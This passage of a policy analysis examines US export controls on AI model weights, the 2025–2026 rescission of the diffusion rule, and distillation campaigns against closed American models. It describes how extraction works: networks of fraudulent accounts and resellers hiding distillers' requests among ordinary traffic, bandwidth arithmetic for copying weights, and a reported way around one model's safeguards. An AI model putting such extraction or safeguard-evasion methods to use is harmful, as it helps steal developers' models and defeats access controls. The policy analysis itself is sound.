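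This is a sensible defense, because a slow connection gives the operator time to notice a theft. But the six-month test applied to each interface separately. Twenty interfaces that each allowed 100 kilobytes a second would all pass, yet a thief who controlled all of them could copy the model in less than 12 days. The text also doesn't mention compressed copies. For a version compressed to half a terabyte to take six months to copy, the operator would have needed a cap of about 32 kilobytes a second.

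The bigger gap was that the rule didn't require developers to protect weights they kept only on their own American servers, unless they had become validated end users. Its security conditions applied only to validated end users and to weights exported under License Exception AIA, and storing a file in the United States isn't an export. A foreign hacker who copied the weights from a server in California would have broken export law as well as the laws against hacking, but an additional offense is unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service.

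### Copying a closed model through its API

BIS chose not to restrict API access, although customers could use it for distillation. Under its guidelines for validated end users, API access would become prohibited only if the government put "equivalent restrictions" on computing resources in the United States.

The one exception was in paragraph 15, which required operators to secure any API above the six-month rate "to prevent model extraction attacks". Security researchers often use that term for training a copy on a model's answers as well as for recovering its weights, so an operator could have read the paragraph as requiring some defense against distillation. But the rest of the paragraph is about weights, and BIS did not explain what it meant by the term.

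Limits on output don't help much here, because a useful set of answers is far smaller than the model. The 800,000 examples behind DeepSeek's distilled models would come to about 32 gigabytes if they averaged 10,000 tokens each. Someone could download them in three days at 127 kilobytes a second.

In January 2025, within weeks of the rule, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. That September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but said its base model had probably learned from AI-written text on public websites. Under Technical Note 3, such text counts as published and would have added nothing to R1's total. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to distill American models and of hiding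 where its requests came from.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later that month, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It described resellers that got around this with large networks of accounts, including one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

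The table estimates how much training data this would have produced, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, and compares it with the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train Kimi K2.

| Company | Exchanges, at least | Abilities sought | Estimated tokens | Share of 15.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | 1.5 billion | 0.01% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers, vision | 34 billion | 0.2% |
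| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, using tools | 130 billion | 0.8% |

Even the largest campaign, MiniMax's, would have been far below ten percent. MiniMax would have had to train on every answer about 12 times to exceed that share in a training run of this size. Technical Note 3 would therefore not have applied to any of the three, even if the companies had kept their models private and BIS had been able to inspect their records.

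Anthropic based its findings on internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These specific claims are good evidence that somebody was collecting answers systematically. But Anthropic competes with the accused companies, did not publish the underlying logs, and included no response from those companies in its post. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the answers improved the resulting models.

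Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chips, because extracting abilities on this scale takes advanced chips. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning than for simple copying, in which Anthropic's own chips produced the answers and the distiller only had to train on them. Training a model with Kimi K2's 32 billion active parameters once on 34 billion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, which a thousand chips each sustaining 10^15 operations a second could do in under two hours. The distiller would still have needed many chips to build its base model, unless it started from an open one.

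### The accusation against Moonshot AI

The most serious accusation came on July 22, 2026, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, identified the model as Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful. Kratsios called the operation covert and industrial in scale. According to ComplexDiscovery, he also alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips through a site in Thailand.

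Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, called the alleged conduct "IP theft and industrial espionage". A Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, had denied distillation the day before Kratsios's post and credited K3's gains to its architecture. Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the new allegations. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded".

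Several researchers were skeptical. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that they pointed to a lack of evidence and that some highlighted K3's technical innovations. Others told CNN that there had been too little time for distillation on the alleged scale. Anthropic announced Fable 5's general release on June 9, about five weeks before K3 appeared. Fable may have been available for even less time, since the US government abruptly withdrew it about a month before K3's launch, according to *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026).

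If K3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, Moonshot would have had to collect more than a million tokens a second to get ten percent of them from Fable in five weeks, which is very unlikely. But the timing doesn't rule out a smaller effort. Moonshot could have gathered several hundred thousand examples in a few days and used them in the final stage of training. DeepSeek's distilled models had improved a lot with that amount of data. The public evidence doesn't show whether Moonshot did this. Anthropic's February report makes it more plausible, but that report was about earlier Claude models.

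The diffusion rule's control on weights would not have applied even if everything Kratsios wrote about distillation was true. Using an API isn't an export of weights, and the distilled share of the training data was almost certainly too small for Technical Note 3 to apply. Moonshot also published K3's weights on July 27, which would have removed them from the control anyway. BIS was reportedly investigating the separate allegation about chips.

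### Did the rule burden the wrong companies?

These controls had the least effect on companies willing to hide what they were doing or publish the result. A lawful developer had to count operations, trace its training data and apply for licenses it would probably not get. BIS expected the whole rule, including the part on chips, to add 800 submissions, and estimated that an electronic license application would take about half an hour. Those estimates cover paperwork but not guards, annual security audits or the work of tracing synthetic data.

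The Federal Register's online record lists 67 public comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security rule. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in its comment that American success in AI depends on spreading American models around the world, because only worldwide use gives developers the data they need for research. It thought DeepSeek's progress had shown that the American lead was far from secure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, likewise expected countries with broad access to the most advanced models to gain a significant strategic edge.

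The argument about data is stronger against limits on API access than against a control on weights. A developer can see how customers use its API, but it may learn nothing from a copy of the model on a customer's own servers. Because BIS had left APIs open and few models were above the threshold, the control on weights would have changed nothing for most foreign customers.

The control would have mattered to customers that need to run a model themselves, such as a bank that can't send its records to another company's servers. A Polish or Brazilian bank would have had almost no chance of getting the weights of a controlled American model, but it could have downloaded a Chinese one without asking permission. Under the control, American developers could have competed for such a customer only by publishing their own weights or offering a weaker model.

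It is hard to say how many customers would have switched because of this. Stanford HAI found that by September 2025, 63 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models. BIS had announced four months earlier that it was rescinding the rule, so the control on weights can't have been the main cause. Most American developers of closed models don't give customers their weights even without an export control. The criticism is therefore right about where the burden fell, but Chinese open models would probably have gained most of these users regardless.

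## What did the May 2025 rescission do, and what applies to derived weights since?

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The control on model weights stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026. BIS has not replaced it with another general control on weights. Exporters of derived models now mostly have to consider who will receive the weights and what those recipients will do with them.

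### The reasons BIS gave

BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks.

Both objections could apply to weights as well as chips. A Polish company faced a presumption of denial that a German one did not, and the ways of counting operations were complex. But BIS didn't say whether it still considered a diverted model dangerous. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (June 2025) noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the weight control, or indicated whether it would abandon the control or bring it back in another form.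 Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) also reported that the administration's new measures did not address closed model weights.

Chips were probably the main concern. Morrison Foerster cited press reports that the announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates and plans for an AI campus there that would reportedly need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The Emirates were not among the listed countries.

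### Still in the Code, but not enforced

In May 2025, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and declined to enforce it, but did not delete it from the Code of Federal Regulations. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission later.

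In a PDF dated May 12, BIS wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, but on its web page of May 13 it wrote that it had "announced" one. The Commerce Department later explained that it had only begun the process and that the old rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress can reject them. The answer, in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), had two parts:

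- The planned rescission was not final, so Congress had nothing to review yet.
- The order not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone. It therefore counted as a rule, and Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO contrasted this with the Department of Education's decision to go a year without telling credit bureaus about missed student-loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the payments, and interest still built up. But Commerce was acting as though the duties in the diffusion rule no longer existed. GAO's distinction is persuasive because an exporter who read the announcement had no practical reason to apply for a license.

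The table shows what this meant for an American company that wanted to send a Brazilian bank the weights of a closed model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and didn't qualify for an exemption.

| Period | Was 4E091 in the Code? | Did the company need a license under it? |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 to May 14, 2025 | Yes | Not yet, because compliance was not due |
| May 15, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | Yes | Yes on paper, but BIS did not enforce this |
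| Since November 19, 2026 | No | No |

GAO's decision did not make BIS start enforcing the rule, but it left exporters in an awkward position. The law firm Pillsbury advised them, specifically mentioning exporters of model weights, to keep checking whether the rule covered their transactions. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so if the company had sent the weights to the bank in September 2025, it could in theory face a case until September 2030.

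The bank might have had a problem too, because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars people from proceeding with a transaction if they know a violation has occurred in connection with it. Pillsbury warned that this prohibition could complicate exports made after the announcement.

A case of this kind was always unlikely, because the company could have pointed to BIS's promise not to enforce the rule and BIS had shown no interest in pursuing anyone. The main risk was that a later administration might take a different view. Rescinding a rule normally changes the law only from the date of rescission, and BIS didn't state in its summary of the November 2026 rule that earlier exports were lawful.

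### The formal rescission

On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The reason for the withdrawal is not publicly known. BIS had written in the government's published agenda that it would rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule, so it might have kept the control on weights.

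A rule that was mostly about renting advanced chips over the internet formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the diffusion rule. The summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentions the rescission but not model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed, along with several license exceptions.

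Morrison Foerster says that BIS rescinded "most" of the diffusion rule but kept some parts, including a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an older foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A minor provision on weights could conceivably remain in the Code too, but it would make little practical difference. Section 734.9(l), which covered models made abroad, applied only to weights described in 4E091, and red flag 28 warned cloud providers about training 4E091 models. Without that entry, neither provision covers any models.

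The November rule is an interim final rule, as the diffusion rule was. BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027, and could still change parts of it, but the rescission is already in force.

Developers therefore no longer need to work out whether a fine-tuned model exceeds the allowance, or whether a closed teacher model supplied more than ten percent of a student model's training. A company can take an open model, add 10^26 operations of private training, and sell the weights to a customer in Poland or Brazil without a license under 4E091.

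### Which controls still reach closed weights?

Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR. Most now probably fall into EAR99, the category for items that the EAR cover but the control list doesn't include. Exporters can send such items to most places without a license, but controls on certain customers and uses still apply.

The most important of these are in part 744. According to Morrison Foerster's June 2025 article, an exporter needs a license to send "any item" if it knows that the item may go to a military-intelligence user or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring the evidence.

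For an unpublished, fine-tuned version of an American closed model, the results now look like this:

- **A commercial bank in Brazil:** the company probably needs no license. Under 4E091, it could have expected a refusal if the model was above the threshold.
- **A Chinese contractor that the company knows works for military intelligence:** the company needs a license, however small the model is.
- **A company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organizations:** the company probably needs a license, depending on the terms of the listing.
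- **Anyone, through a public download:** the company needs no license, because published technology is outside the EAR.

These controls are broader than 4E091 in one way, because they have no compute threshold. Even a one-billion-parameter student model can require a license, depending on the customer. But the controls are much easier for a dishonest customer to avoid, because they depend on what the exporter knows. Under 4E091, sending a controlled model to a company in Brazil required a license even if nobody had reason to suspect the company.

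Sanctions work similarly. The Treasury Department bars most dealings with the people and companies on its lists, and with some countries, such as Iran. These bans depend on who the customer is, so they apply whether the model came from training, compression or distillation.

### The May 2025 guidance on training

BIS issued three guidance documents when it announced the rescission. Two of them affect how people can make derived models, though none controls weights as such.

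One is a policy statement on the use of American chips to train AI models. BIS warned that giving a company based in China or another D:5 country access to advanced chips for training could contribute to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Morrison Foerster describes two questions for an exporter or cloud provider to ask:

1. Will the customer use the chips to train an AI model for a company based in a D:5 country? If so, this is a red flag, and the provider has to investigate.
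2. Does the provider know that the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose? If so, it needs a license.

The policy statement also covers "support" from Americans, including contracts, services and employment, which the diffusion rule did not cover. The Chinese military researchers behind ChatBIT could adapt Llama 2 without a license because its weights were public. But an American engineer who knowingly helped them fine-tune it for military intelligence could need a license from BIS for that help.

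The other relevant document concerns Chinese chips. BIS presumes that China's advanced chips, including some in Huawei's Ascend series, were made in violation of US export law, so using them without authorization may violate General Prohibition 10. A developer that fine-tunes an open model on Ascend chips could violate that prohibition because of the hardware, whatever the model's origin.

### Controlling chips instead of weights

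The November 2026 rule goes further than the guidance because it applies regardless of military purpose. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. A data center that starts serving such customers later needs a license too. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

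This reverses part of a long-standing policy. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore go to third countries to rent chips they could not have bought without a license.

The new limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data center or several linked ones. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. For 16-bit calculations, 12 million units equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at full speed. A training run might reach 40 percent of that, or 3 × 10^17.

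At that rate, a Chinese company would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but making the largest of DeepSeek's distilled models would take about three hours, assuming 10,000 tokens per training example. The rule seriously hinders training a large model from scratch abroad but does very little to stop fine-tuning or distillation.

BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when they are for American companies. Under the diffusion rule, the Brazilian bank had a much better chance of getting chips than weights. It now needs a license for its chips but usually not for the weights it runs on them.

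### The restriction on two Claude models

The government restricted foreign access to closed American models once in 2026, without using 4E091. On June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time.

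Anthropic wrote that the directive gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed the technique and that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government did not publish its evidence.

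According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. In a June 18 letter to Commerce about it, several House members wrote that they understood Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter under section 744.22(b) of the EAR (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). BIS uses such letters to tell a company directly that it needs a license for something that would not otherwise require one. The section concerns military-intelligence uses, but the license requirement reportedly covered all foreign persons worldwide.

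The letter's legal basis was doubtful. As Wiley's alert explains, BIS had long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export, so long as they can't download it and receive no code or controlled technology. A customer who chats with Claude never receives its weights. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter was clearly aimed at the models themselves rather than the technical information in Claude's answers, and Commerce probably had not relied on the control-list entry for weights.

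The government lifted the restriction in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The letter cited "significant progress" in the talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

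This approach was faster than writing a regulation, but it gave exporters much less guidance than the diffusion rule, which had definitions, exemptions and a way to ask for a classification. In July, Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June directive and that no review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

It is also unclear how the directive would have applied to derived models. Commerce named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately, even though they are the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos. That might suggest each version needed its own mention. But a slightly compressed copy of Fable 5 would still ordinarily count as Fable 5, and Commerce would hardly have let Anthropic avoid the order by making one. The directive didn't mention individual outputs, so it probably didn't cover a student model that another company had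 trained on Fable's answers.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2, set up a separate framework for new models, under which AI companies voluntarily cooperate with the government on releasing frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered, so outsiders could not tell when a fine-tuned or distilled model would count as a new one.

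### Measures on distillation and open weights

The diffusion rule treated distillation as a question of how to classify the student model, but the government has since treated it mainly as misconduct by foreign companies. The table shows what each measure since May 2025 regulates.

| Measure | Status | What does it regulate? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Policy document | Nothing directly; it encourages open weights |
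| White House memorandum NSTM-4, April 2026 | Policy document | Nothing directly; it treats copying as a security threat |
| H.R. 8283, April 2026 | Approved by a House committee | Companies that copy closed models |
| Bill on sharing information about attacks | Introduced | Neither weights nor copying; it would help developers cooperate |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Withdrawn | Access to two named models |
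| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | In effect, with an unpublished framework | Release of new models, through voluntary cooperation |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force | Chips and the companies that use them |

The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's general strategy for AI, encouraged developers to release open-weight models and called for exporting American AI, including models, to allies. This was close to the opposite of the diffusion rule's approach to closed weights, but the plan did not itself change the EAR.

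On April 23, 2026, the White House science office released NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by Kratsios. It designated foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank. The science office doesn't write export rules, so the memorandum could not require anyone to get a license.

A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes. The vote was 43 to 0. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, lists a vote by the full House as pending. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

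The bill would have the government assess foreign "model extraction attacks" on closed American models and publish a list of the attackers. It would also authorize the government to sanction them and add them to the Entity List. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that distillation lets China get around chip controls by copying American models instead of training its own.

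H.R. 8283 avoids the main weakness of the ten percent test: a model can improve a lot even when a strong teacher's answers make up a tiny share of its training. The government could act against a company for how it obtained the answers, without working out what share of the student's training they accounted for. It also wouldn't need to restrict a weak phone model just because the teacher was powerful.

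It is hard to define what counts as an attack. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's purpose and thinks existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably inadequate. But it argues that the bill defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on violations of terms of service, which developers write and can change themselves. A small foreign startup that trains on answers it paid for might break those terms just as clearly as a company using thousands of fraudulent accounts, so Congress would do better to base the definition on deception or the scale of the copying.

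Adding a company to the Entity List would also do nothing about models it had already published. If the government proved its accusation against Moonshot AI, it could list the company, but people would still have Kimi K3. Listing might add fairly little to the restrictions on chips, since Chinese companies already need licenses for advanced ones. Sanctions could hurt the company more by cutting it off from American customers and payments.

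A bipartisan group in both houses of Congress has proposed a less punitive measure, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would let AI developers and security researchers share more information about distillation attacks and other threats, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Rep. Whitesides' office. Sharing information could help with a problem Anthropic described, in which resellers spread their requests over large networks of accounts. A developer can see only the accounts on its own service, so it may miss a campaign that uses several companies' models.

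None of these measures requires a license to publish weights. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter against "premature restrictions" on open models were therefore opposing a possible future policy, not an existing export control. Commerce also couldn't simply repeat the June directive for a model that is already public. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled the servers that held the weights, but, as Tech Policy Press points out, nobody can practically contain published weights.
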